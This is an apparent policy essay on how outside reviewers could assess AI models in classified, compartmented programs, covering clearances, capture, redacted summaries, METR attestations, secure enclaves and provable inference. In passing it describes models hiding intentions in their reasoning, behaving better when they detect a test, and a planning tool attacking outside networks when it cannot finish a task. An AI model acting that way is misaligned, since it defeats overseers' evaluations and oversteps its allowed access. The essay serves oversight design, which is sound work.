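Access by request can work while relations are good. In a compartmented program, though, a reviewer may have to send eight requests to eight different managers, and any one of them can leave a gap in the safety case by withholding access. Access by right would shift the burden from the reviewer to the managers, provided the law covered everything about a model's training, internals, tests and use. The law should also set a deadline measured in days and treat a long delay in replying as a refusal,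 as the Safety Board already does.

The person who runs the program should not choose its reviewers. Hastings-Woodhouse would borrow the Safety Board's method of appointment, under which no party may hold more than three of the five seats and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. A list for AI would be harder to write because experts disagree about what counts as expertise in AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. The appointment process is also slow and can leave seats empty, as it has at the Safety Board. A safety office would therefore need permanent staff who keep their access when it has no confirmed leader.

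Like OpenAI, a program has a legitimate reason to screen the people it admits. But it might reject a reviewer for being troublesome and call that a security decision. A security office outside the program could do the screening and give its reasons to whoever appointed the reviewer.

In 2024, a new Top Secret clearance typically took about eight months, although a 2004 law had set a target of 60 days, on average, for the fastest 90 percent of decisions. Eight months is twice the length of Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI. Clearances are also generally open only to US citizens, which would rule out many of the people who understand these models best. A safety office would therefore have to clear a reserve of experts before it needed them, or rely on people who already have clearances, such as the research centers' staff. It would still have to get them read in to each compartment.

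### How many reviewers, and how widely cleared

A program could try to limit the risk by giving each reviewer access to only a few compartments. To see how this affects the chance of finding a hazard, suppose a program has eight compartments and gives each reviewer access to three, chosen at random. Only someone with access to two particular compartments, say those with the training data and the test results, can see the hazard.

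There are 56 ways to choose three compartments from eight. Six of them include both of the compartments that matter, because the third can be any of the remaining six. One reviewer therefore has a chance of 6/56, or about 11 percent, of seeing the hazard. With five reviewers whose compartments are chosen independently, the chance that at least one sees it is

1 − (50/56)^5 ≈ 0.43

or 43 percent. If the hazard is visible only to someone who sees three particular compartments, just one choice in 56 will do. The chance falls to 2 percent for one reviewer and 9 percent for five.

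A sensible program would plan assignments so that every pair of compartments had at least one reviewer with access to both. With eight compartments and three admissions per reviewer, a reviewer admitted to one compartment can see only two of the other seven, so each compartment needs at least four reviewers. That makes at least 8 × 4 = 32 admissions, which requires at least 11 reviewers. Eleven are enough if the program plans their assignments well. If it assigned them at random, a particular pair would have only a 71 percent chance of being covered.

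The table compares several designs. The last column is based on the assumptions that each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking everything they can access, and that the secrets are spread evenly across the compartments.

| Design | Sees a hazard that needs two compartments | Sees a hazard that needs three | Most that one person can leak | Average share of secrets leaked per year |
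|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers with three compartments each, at random | 43% | 9% | Three-eighths | 0.19% |
| Eleven reviewers with three each, planned | 100% | 20% | Three-eighths | 0.41% |
| Six reviewers with four each, planned | 100% | 43% | Half | 0.30% |
| One reviewer with all eight | 100% | 100% | Everything | 0.10% |
| Two reviewers with all eight | 100% | 100% | Everything | 0.20% |

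On these assumptions, the single reviewer is the best at seeing hazards and poses the smallest average risk. She would pose the greater average risk only if she were more than four times as likely to leak as each of the eleven. That could easily happen, since a foreign intelligence service would rather recruit her than any of them. The average also does not show the worst case, in which the program loses all eight compartments at once. That may be far more than eight times as bad as losing one, if a thief needs the parts together to build a copy.

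A reviewer who sees two facts may also fail to connect them. If a reviewer who sees both notices the danger half the time, one person with full access will miss half of such hazards, and two working separately will miss a quarter. Under the eleven-person plan, 23 of the 28 pairs would have only one reviewer. Two or three people with full access therefore look better than either extreme, provided the program can accept the risk that one of them is a spy.

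### The widely cleared insider

That risk is real. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked in counterintelligence, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia at intervals between 1979 and 2001. He gave them thousands of pages of documents and the names of Soviet officers who secretly worked for the United States. The Soviet Union executed two of those officers, whom Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer spying for the Soviets, had also betrayed. For about a year from 1990, Hanssen worked on the FBI's inspection staff and traveled to the bureau's field offices.

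The Hanssen case counts against giving reviewers wide clearances. He had a legitimate reason to see much of what he sold, and he had passed the FBI's vetting. Stricter compartments would have reduced the damage. A spy among an AI program's safety staff might do more harm, because she could hand over both the methods for training a model and her office's list of its weaknesses.

Keeping the team small partly addresses the risk of giving safety staff such broad access. A security office could investigate two or three people thoroughly and often, whereas the FBI never gave Hanssen a lie detector test in his 25-year career. Lie detectors are unreliable, but regular checks on his money and travel might have raised suspicions. The Pentagon could give the team access by adding safety posts to its existing list of positions with access to every special-access program.

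Supervised reading rooms would help with documents. The reviewer would read them on a machine that the program controls, with no way to copy or print them, and leave her notes there. OpenAI similarly requires its assessors to work on site with devices that it provides. The reviewer could still remember what she reads, though she could not memorize a model's weights. A guard from a separate security office would be a better supervisor than a program engineer, who would learn what she suspects by watching her read.

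Logs are useful only if somebody reads them. Hanssen searched the FBI's case database for his own name to find out whether the bureau was investigating him. The system recorded the searches, but nobody acted on them until investigators already suspected him. A safety office's log should list who opened each document, when and for how long, and a security officer should regularly check it for reading unrelated to the current review. The program's manager should not see the log during the review, because it would show what the reviewer was looking into.

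Reviewers can also divide their own work. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This limits what any one employee can leak. A safety office that divided its own staff this way would need at least one reviewer who could see all of its work. Otherwise, the safety evidence would again be split among people who each saw only part of it.

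These measures would make a leak less likely and easier to trace, but a careful spy could still get past them. A program would have to accept some risk to let safety staff see the whole program. That risk seems reasonable for the two or three people who need such access, in a program that already trusts some managers and system administrators with as much, but it would be much harder to justify for a staff of fifty.

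### Reviewers who become too friendly

A reviewer with full access can still fail if she comes to share the outlook of the program's staff, a problem known as capture. This can happen without threats if she likes the engineers, hopes to work with them one day, or stops questioning assumptions that everybody around her accepts.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. He argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

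Gyges is right about the authority, and his concern about social ties is fair. But he goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. He wrote before METR's team started work, and METR has since told readers that Anthropic removed most of its best evidence, a disclosure that a captured reviewer might have left out. Still, disclosing a restriction is easier than telling a friend that a model should not be released, and it is too early to know how METR would handle that.

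Financial ties can also compromise a reviewer's independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's independence is less clear. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Such work could be valuable for safety, but a classified program should not count it as independent review.

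So few people are qualified that a program cannot exclude everyone with friends in the industry. It could require reviewers to declare their ties, pay them from a budget the program does not control, and bar them from working for the program for a year or two afterwards. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Rotating reviewers would also help, though each replacement would need months to get cleared and more time to learn the program.

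Companies can also influence reviewers through reporting rules. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal for security flaws, which criminals could otherwise exploit. In a secret program with no publication date, the manager could keep asking for more time, and a friendly reviewer might keep agreeing.

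### Losing a clearance

A reviewer who loses her clearance cannot do her job and may be unable to take another in the same field. Fear of losing it can therefore silence her even if her judgment is still independent, and her managers may never need to revoke it.

The best-known case is Robert Oppenheimer's. After the war he advised the Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1949 he opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In June 1954 the commission voted four to one to deny him clearance, one day before his consulting contract was due to end. The majority cited defects in his character and his past associations with Communists, but his advice on the bomb was also examined at length at the hearing. In 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the process had been flawed.

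Reviewers who lost their clearances today would get limited help from the courts. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Agencies have their own appeal procedures, and the law forbids them to withdraw a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure, but a reviewer's ordinary criticism might not count as one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that contractors are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which could be hard to prove for risks as disputed as those from AI. She mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

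Removing someone from a compartment is even easier, because an official can decide that she no longer needs to know, without accusing her of anything. She would keep her clearance but lose access to the evidence.

A fixed term and a rule that only an official outside the program can end her access would give a safety reviewer some protection. The rule could also require that official to send Congress written reasons. Such rules are weaker in practice than they appear. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

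A program should be able to suspend a reviewer's access at once if it suspects her of spying. A second reviewer with the same access could take over her files the same day. The review would then continue during a genuine security case, and a manager who wanted to bury a finding would gain little by suspending one person.

The remedies for capture and for pressure can work against each other. A ten-year term protects a reviewer from managers who would like to replace her, but it also gives her time to become friends with them. Frequent rotation breaks up such friendships but leaves new reviewers without the standing to resist pressure. One compromise is a single nonrenewable term of four or five years, so that neither of the two reviewers has to please anyone to keep the job. Their terms would be staggered so that one of them always knows the program.

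## Reviewing when full access is refused

A program may refuse to admit even two reviewers to all its compartments, or may still be vetting them when it has to decide whether to use a model. A reviewer without full access can read a sanitized summary, test the model on invented material, rely on someone who has seen the originals, or have a machine run an agreed test and show only the result. People have tried each of these on military or commercial secrets, with mixed results.

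### Sanitized summaries

Someone inside the compartment has to write a sanitized summary, because nobody else may read the original. The writer typically works for the program, and a security officer then checks the text for secrets. US intelligence agencies have a standard layout for this, called a tear line, with the full report above the line and a version for readers with less access below it. The lower version gives the substance but omits sources, collection methods and operational details. A summary of a model's test report would probably also leave out the wording of secret prompts and any figures showing how well a weapon works.

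A summary can omit the writer's uncertainty as well as the secrets. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

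The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. The uncertainty mattered because METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in mid-July was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

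Summaries can also contain mistakes. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small, which makes each answer matter more. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. A thin summary can therefore lead reviewers to reject a sound claim as well as to accept a weak one.

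A reviewer can test a summary by asking for a second reader who is cleared to see the original but does not work for the program. The second reader should write down the original's main safety findings before opening the summary, so that the summary does not shape what she looks for. The reviewer then asks her a few narrow questions. Is an important finding missing? Did a range become a single number, or "plausible" become "unlikely"? Would anything the writer removed change the conclusion? She can answer yes or no without revealing much. Even if she answers yes and cannot explain why, the reviewer learns not to rely on the summary.

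The second reader needs technical skill as well as a clearance. A security officer could confirm that a summary contains no secrets without noticing that it omits a safety finding. Even a skilled reader can only compare the summary with the original report, so the comparison won't reveal failed runs that the test team left out of the original.

### Stand-in test material

A program that cannot show a reviewer its classified test material can sometimes substitute invented material that resembles it. Anthropic and the NNSA, the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons plants, did this to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. NNSA staff had spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude models in a secure environment, so they knew what a worrying conversation looked like. But they could not share the classified knowledge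 behind their judgment with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations with them.

The NNSA instead wrote a list of warning signs, at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, to separate possible weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. In 2025 Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the company generated more than 300 synthetic prompts from examples the NNSA had supplied (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked each label. The company then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

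In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right. These figures reveal roughly how many harmless prompts the test contained. Every mistake was a worrying prompt that the classifier missed, so if *w* is the share of prompts that were worrying,

0.052 × *w* = 0.038

and *w* is about 0.73. In a set of 300, that would be about 220 worrying prompts and 80 harmless ones.

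Zero false alarms in 80 tries is a good result, but a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3.7 percent would achieve it about one time in 20. Even a much lower rate could be a nuisance. If users had 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 worrying ones, a classifier with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations to catch nine or ten of the worrying ones.

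The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began using it on part of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. Another tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic staff who were testing the company's defenses and did not know the classifier was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well on real conversations. Its detection rate on real traffic would be hard to calculate, because nobody knows how many worrying conversations it missed.

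The test is good evidence that the classifier agrees with the NNSA about cases both sides may see, but weaker evidence about the most sensitive cases. The NNSA could not put a question on the list or among the examples if the question's details alone would reveal a secret of weapon design. The agency could check for this gap by running the finished classifier on secret prompts in its own secure environment and telling Anthropic only the score.

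The same kind of comparison would help a reviewer of the military planning tool. The program could write campaigns for her with invented forces and geography, but these might be easier than real ones or obviously artificial to the model. Somebody inside the compartment could measure the difference by running the model on 200 invented scenarios and 200 real ones. If the model gave unsafe advice in 8 invented scenarios and 9 real ones, the reviewer could make good use of the invented set. If the counts were 8 and 40, she would know, without seeing a real scenario, that the invented set was misleading.

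### Attestation

An *attestation* is a signed statement by someone who saw the full evidence, for people who did not. METR has written several about Anthropic's risk reports. These attestations are useful examples because METR explains in detail what it saw and what it could not check.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report with its planned redactions marked. METR also saw Anthropic's unredacted internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not reached an important autonomy threshold.

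Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what kind of material the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were correct, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any removed passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ. Of the redacted material, METR thought only the part about those differences, which included estimates of the growth in computing power, was important to its assessment. Anthropic described some of that part in the public version at METR's suggestion.

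METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. The public can read the questions but not the answers. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

In one of its answers, Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that learns to make its reasoning look good may also learn to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. If METR had accepted the first answer without question, its attestation would have repeated a claim that the company's own evidence did not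 support.

Readers who accept METR's conclusion still have to trust both METR's judgment and Anthropic's word on some facts. METR could not directly verify the estimates of computing power, and it depended on Anthropic to choose representative documents and answer honestly.

The marked redactions can also be a poor guide to how much readers are missing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about the later model Claude Opus 4.6, found five redactions. Anthropic had labeled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR said one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that part of another passage could be made public with little downside. It thought revealing all five passages would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk.

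But Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR did not review whether the report should have included the information in those answers. Readers cannot see when a company withholds such information, because a fact that was never in the report leaves no redaction. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that its scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4 percent of the tasks. Anthropic staff then did a basic check by hand, which largely reassured METR.

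Anthropic could also veto that review, and it had the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic vetoed neither review, and METR did not change its conclusions. Yet a veto can mislead readers even if the published reviews are honest, because readers cannot tell whether a company has blocked an unfavorable one. METR's early 2026 study of four companies had a similar weakness, because METR let any company withdraw silently before it approved the use of its private information, and noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

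An attestation is most useful for narrow facts. For example, a cleared reader could confirm that a list of test runs is complete, and another could repeat the check. Judgments are harder to convey. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research, METR wrote that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information. Readers of the assessment learn what METR concluded, but they can't check whether the unpublished evidence would lead them to the same conclusion.

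Anthropic has since shown the text it redacted to an internal team and promised it to some outside reviewers. It asks both groups whether the redactions are appropriate. A classified program that already has cleared reviewers could easily do the same. The reviewers should say which facts they checked themselves and which they accepted from the program.

### Information barriers for warheads

Arms inspectors have worked for decades on tests that reveal only an agreed result. If a country promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead, inspectors want to confirm that the container holds a real one, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal secrets of the warhead's design.

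An *information barrier* is equipment that takes the measurements, hides them and shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a red or green light. Some barriers check for agreed properties, such as weapons-grade plutonium above a certain mass. Others compare the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

Both sides have to trust the equipment. The country fears that the equipment might secretly record the weapon's design, and the inspector fears that somebody has rigged the green light. One remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated an information barrier to Russian visitors, using a plutonium weapon component. Britain and Norway later developed one together and held a practice inspection with radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead.

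In 2014 the researchers Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret measurements in the first place. Suppose a detector behind a genuine warhead would count 300 neutrons at one point and 700 at another. The country secretly preloads the detectors with 700 and 300, so that after the measurement

preloaded count + new count = 1,000

at both points, apart from random variation. The inspector sees the same total everywhere and learns nothing about the design. A fake would produce uneven totals, unless the country had prepared the detectors to suit it. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which preloaded detectors to use with the object and which with the genuine warhead. Researchers demonstrated the principle two years later with arrangements of metal cubes.

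### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* applies a similar idea to computing. This protected part of a computer encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from all the software the enclave is running. Each side can compare this fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use. Changing even one character of the software would produce a different fingerprint.

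This would help when a developer will not hand over its model and an evaluator wants to keep its own test questions from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protected the evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

Early trials involved very little that needed protection. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by staff from Anthropic, the UK's AI institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. They used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes, but moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds. Participants spent most of the remaining time writing the test and agreeing on it.

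Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in an enclave that could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, cost $5.80 and would take about 15 hours at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with $0.12 and eight minutes for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The compressed model also scored lower on a general knowledge test, 51.4 percent against 58.9 percent, so the reviewer would be testing a slightly worse model than the one people use.

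Newer GPUs can work inside enclaves, which greatly reduces the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the protection reduced tokens processed per second by 17.7 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 21.1 percent for one with 30 billion. A slowdown of this size matters little for a safety test, though it is well above the 5 percent that enclave developers often cite.

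The first trial with real secrets on both sides was announced in August 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model with secret weights. One evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts that the industry group MLCommons had kept in reserve and no model had ever processed. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers.

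Both sides agree on a test and start an enclave, and each checks the enclave's fingerprint. They can practice with a fake model and fake questions. Each side then encrypts its real material and sends it to the enclave, and both approve the code that will run. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to the agreed recipients. In this trial, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the aim to keeping a student from seeing an exam in advance.

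The trial is strong evidence that the method can work on a commercial model, but AVERI still had to trust Google. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect some of the proprietary software that ran the model. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in the company. They write that the main obstacle is now legal agreements and code review rather than computing. The model in the trial ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the largest models need many GPUs.

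OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the 2024 pilot exposed missing features, but does not say that it protected real secrets. The 2026 trial did protect real secrets. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on further confidential evaluations.

Enclaves could also help a divided program check whether its test questions appear in the training data. If the company refuses to show its data to the test team, and the test team can't show the company its classified questions, they could load both into an enclave that reports only how many of the questions appear in the data. A count of zero would make it much less likely that the model had memorized the answers, although a search for exact wording would miss paraphrases. The program would need to put the enclave on a network approved for its secrets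 and accept the risk of flaws in the chip, since researchers have found ways to extract data from earlier enclaves.

### Cryptographic proofs

A *cryptographic proof* of a computation lets someone verify the result without repeating the work or trusting the computer that did it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider can then produce a proof that those weights generated it, which would be impossible if it had secretly switched to a cheaper model.

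*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve generated proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 110 tokens per second on one GPU. But *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Proving every answer in a safety test that normally costs $1,000 could therefore cost up to about $95,000.

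A reviewer could save money by asking for proofs of a random sample. Suppose a military unit has quietly replaced the approved model for 5 percent of its answers. If she picks 100 recorded answers at random, the chance that at least one comes from the wrong model is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

or 99.4 percent. Proving one answer in every hundred would roughly double the unit's computing bill. But if the unit used the other model for only one answer in 10,000, a sample of 100 would have a 1 percent chance of catching it. She would also have to choose the sample after the unit had recorded its answers, so that it could not prepare.

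This would be a good way to confirm that a unit was still using the model a reviewer had approved, but it would provide no evidence about whether she had been right to approve it.

### Hazards nobody thought to test for

People must choose in advance what information barriers, enclaves and proofs will check. Suppose the Army had put an information barrier at Oak Ridge in 1944 and set it to show a green light if the plant held less uranium-235 than a bomb needed. The light would correctly have shown green while the tanks became more dangerous. The barrier would also have hidden the container of liquid that, by Feynman's account, led Segrè to discover the danger.

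An enclave could likewise run 10,000 agreed questions on the planning tool and correctly report that it gave no unsafe advice. The tool might still attack an outside network when it could not finish a task, and the test would miss this if it included no impossible tasks. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could also do so inside an enclave. The fingerprint would guarantee that the score was genuine, but the score could still be a poor guide to real use.

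Releasing more information can reduce this problem. AVERI's staff read the model's answers, so they had a chance to notice anything odd they had not been looking for. An enclave that released only "pass" or "fail" would have protected more secrets but given them no such chance. A program that uses these methods should still let at least one person look at the original evidence without a fixed list of questions.

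The table shows how each method could help with the four kinds of evidence. It leaves out warhead barriers, which measure physical objects. Most of the uses it lists for enclaves and proofs are possibilities rather than established practice.

| Method | Training data | Model internals | Test results | Deployment plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitized summary | Shows sources and filters, but may miss a few planted documents | Can report findings, but may omit which kinds of deception the tools miss | Gives scores and conditions, but usually not full transcripts | Can describe tasks and safeguards without dates or places |
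| Stand-in material | Can test whether filters catch invented secrets | Can show how internals respond to invented scenarios | Useful if somebody compares the scores with those on real material | Can test instructions on invented missions |
| Attestation | A cleared reader can confirm that someone searched the whole set | A cleared expert can judge the measurements | A cleared reader can confirm that no runs are missing | A cleared reader can judge whether the tests resemble real use |
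| Secure enclave | Can search for secret test questions | Can run agreed measurements without revealing the weights | Can run secret questions on a secret model | Can confirm which model and software are running |
| Cryptographic proof | Little use at present | Can tie an answer to one set of weights, but not explain it | Can show that the approved model gave the answers | Can show that a unit has not switched models |

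## Signing off when some evidence is unseen

Even if a program uses all of these methods, its reviewer probably won't see all of the evidence, and somebody still has to decide whether officers may use the model. Suppose a civilian board of technical experts, like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, makes that decision, and the reviewer of the military planning tool has just given the board her findings.

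### Going through the claims

The program wants one headquarters to use the tool for six months. Its safety case makes six claims. The reviewer has marked each claim "seen" if she examined the evidence herself, "attested" if she relied on another cleared reader's attestation, and "unseen" if she has only the program's word.

| Claim | Status | What fails if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model gave unsafe advice in 4 of 1,000 test scenarios, and no runs are missing | Seen | The estimate of how often its advice is unsafe |
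| 2. The test questions were not in the training data | Attested | The same estimate, because the model may have remembered the answers |
| 3. The model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test | Unseen | The same estimate, which could be far too low |
| 4. The live data resemble the test data | Attested | The same estimate, for any kind of data the tests left out |
| 5. The network blocks the tool from every outside system | Seen | The conclusion that the tool cannot break into other systems |
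| 6. An officer carefully checks each plan before anyone acts on it | Unseen | The conclusion that people will catch most bad advice |

Claim 5 does not depend on the others. The block works however the model behaves, unless the block has a flaw that the model can exploit. So the board can be fairly confident that the tool will not break into other systems, even if both unseen claims are false.

The number of unsafe plans that officers carry out depends on both unseen claims. Suppose careful officers catch 90 percent of the unsafe plans and hurried ones catch half. Suppose also that if claim 3 is false, the model produces 100 unsafe plans per 1,000 in real use instead of 4, as in the earlier example. The number that get past the officers, per 1,000, is then:

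- 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 if both claims are true
- 4 × 0.5 = 2 if only claim 6 is false
- 100 × 0.1 = 10 if only claim 3 is false
- 100 × 0.5 = 50 if both are false

Claim 3 matters more on these figures, so the reviewer should press hardest for evidence about the model's internals. Meanwhile, the board could approve the tool for exercises without real forces, where an unsafe plan would not kill anyone.

### Three rules for unseen claims

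The simplest rule is to treat a claim as unproven if the board hasn't seen the evidence for it. The board would then refuse to let the headquarters use the tool for real operations. This gives managers a reason to open their files, because refusing access weakens the case for their own programs. But the missing evidence may belong to an intelligence agency that loses nothing if the board rejects the tool.

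The rule can also make people less safe if the old way of working is dangerous. Suppose that without the tool, 2 unsafe plans in 1,000 get past the officers, and that claim 6 is true. If *q* is the chance that claim 3 is false, using the tool is as risky as waiting when

0.4 × (1 − *q*) + 10 × *q* = 2

which gives a *q* of about 0.17. If the board thinks claim 3 is less likely than that to be false, delay is the more dangerous choice. A real board would have to guess most of these numbers. It should also remember that a flaw in the model could affect many plans at once, whereas human planners are less likely to all make the same mistake in the same week.

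A second rule lets the board accept an attestation under conditions it sets in advance. The reader must not report to the program. She must have examined the original evidence for the version of the model the officers will use, and must list anything she took on trust. The claim should also be a fact that another reader could check. Claim 2 qualifies if she searched the whole training set for the questions. Claim 4 is harder, because it takes judgment to say whether two sets of data "resemble" each other. She could instead confirm that the tests covered every source in the live feed.

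This rule is useful when time is short, because a reader who already has access to the compartment might finish in days, while a new reviewer could wait months for a clearance. The board could even turn part of claim 3 into something a reader can attest to, such as the results of 500 scenarios that the model ran with and without obvious signs of a test.

The third rule lets a named official accept the remaining risk in writing. The Pentagon already does this for hazards in weapons programs. A program manager can accept a medium or low risk, but a high one goes to the military service's top acquisition official. This rule is the fastest of the three and suits a real emergency, such as an attack that the headquarters cannot plan for in time without the tool. It also makes one person answerable for the decision.

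Its weakness is that nobody has measured the risk the official accepts. An official who knows that a pump fails once in 10,000 hours can weigh that against the cost of replacing it. With claim 3, the official would not know whether 0.4 or 10 unsafe plans per 1,000 would get through. Signing could also become routine.

The written acceptance should name each claim whose evidence the signer has not seen, describe the worst plausible result if the claim is false, and explain why the decision cannot wait. The signer should work outside the program. The acceptance should expire after perhaps 30 days, and a copy should go to a congressional committee with access.

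The board would do best to use the rules in that order, first treating unseen claims as unproven, then accepting attestations of narrow facts, and sending only what is left to an official. It could approve the planning tool for exercises now and ask for an attestation on claim 3 within two weeks. The headquarters could use the tool for real operations before then only if an official signed for it.

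### Access records, deadlines and appeals

The board cannot apply any of these rules unless it knows what evidence the reviewer did not see. Her access record should list each request with its date, the claim it bears on, the answer, the reason, and the name of the person who decided. If she received a summary or an attestation instead of the original, the record should also include the name of the person who wrote the substitute.

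An entry in the reviewer's record might read: "On March 3, I asked for measurements of the model's internals for claim 3. On March 7, the compartment's manager refused because the measurements would reveal an intelligence source, and offered a two-page summary by the same team." The board can then see which claim is in doubt and whom to question. The record may itself be secret, but the reviewer could publish the number of requests and refusals.

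Each request also needs a deadline, perhaps five working days, or one day in an emergency. A request still unanswered by then should count as refused by the head of the program, so that the reviewer can appeal.

The appeal should go to an official above all the compartments concerned, because an official who runs only one of them may value its secrets more than another program's safety. For compartments within the Pentagon, that could be the deputy secretary of defense. If the evidence includes CIA intelligence, the deputy secretary cannot overrule the agency, and only the president is above both. The president would have to delegate the job in advance, since few presidents will have time to settle a dispute over a test report. The official should rule within days and give the board written reasons.

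A reviewer cannot record a program's refusal if she does not know the program exists. The Pentagon's central office for special-access programs could search its list for other programs that hold evidence about the same model, and one of its officials should sign a statement of the result. If the official found such a program but could not name it, the board would at least know that the record was incomplete.

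### The images of Columbia

Seven astronauts died when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003. A large piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing about 82 seconds after its launch on January 16. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day but had no clear view of the damage, so they wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

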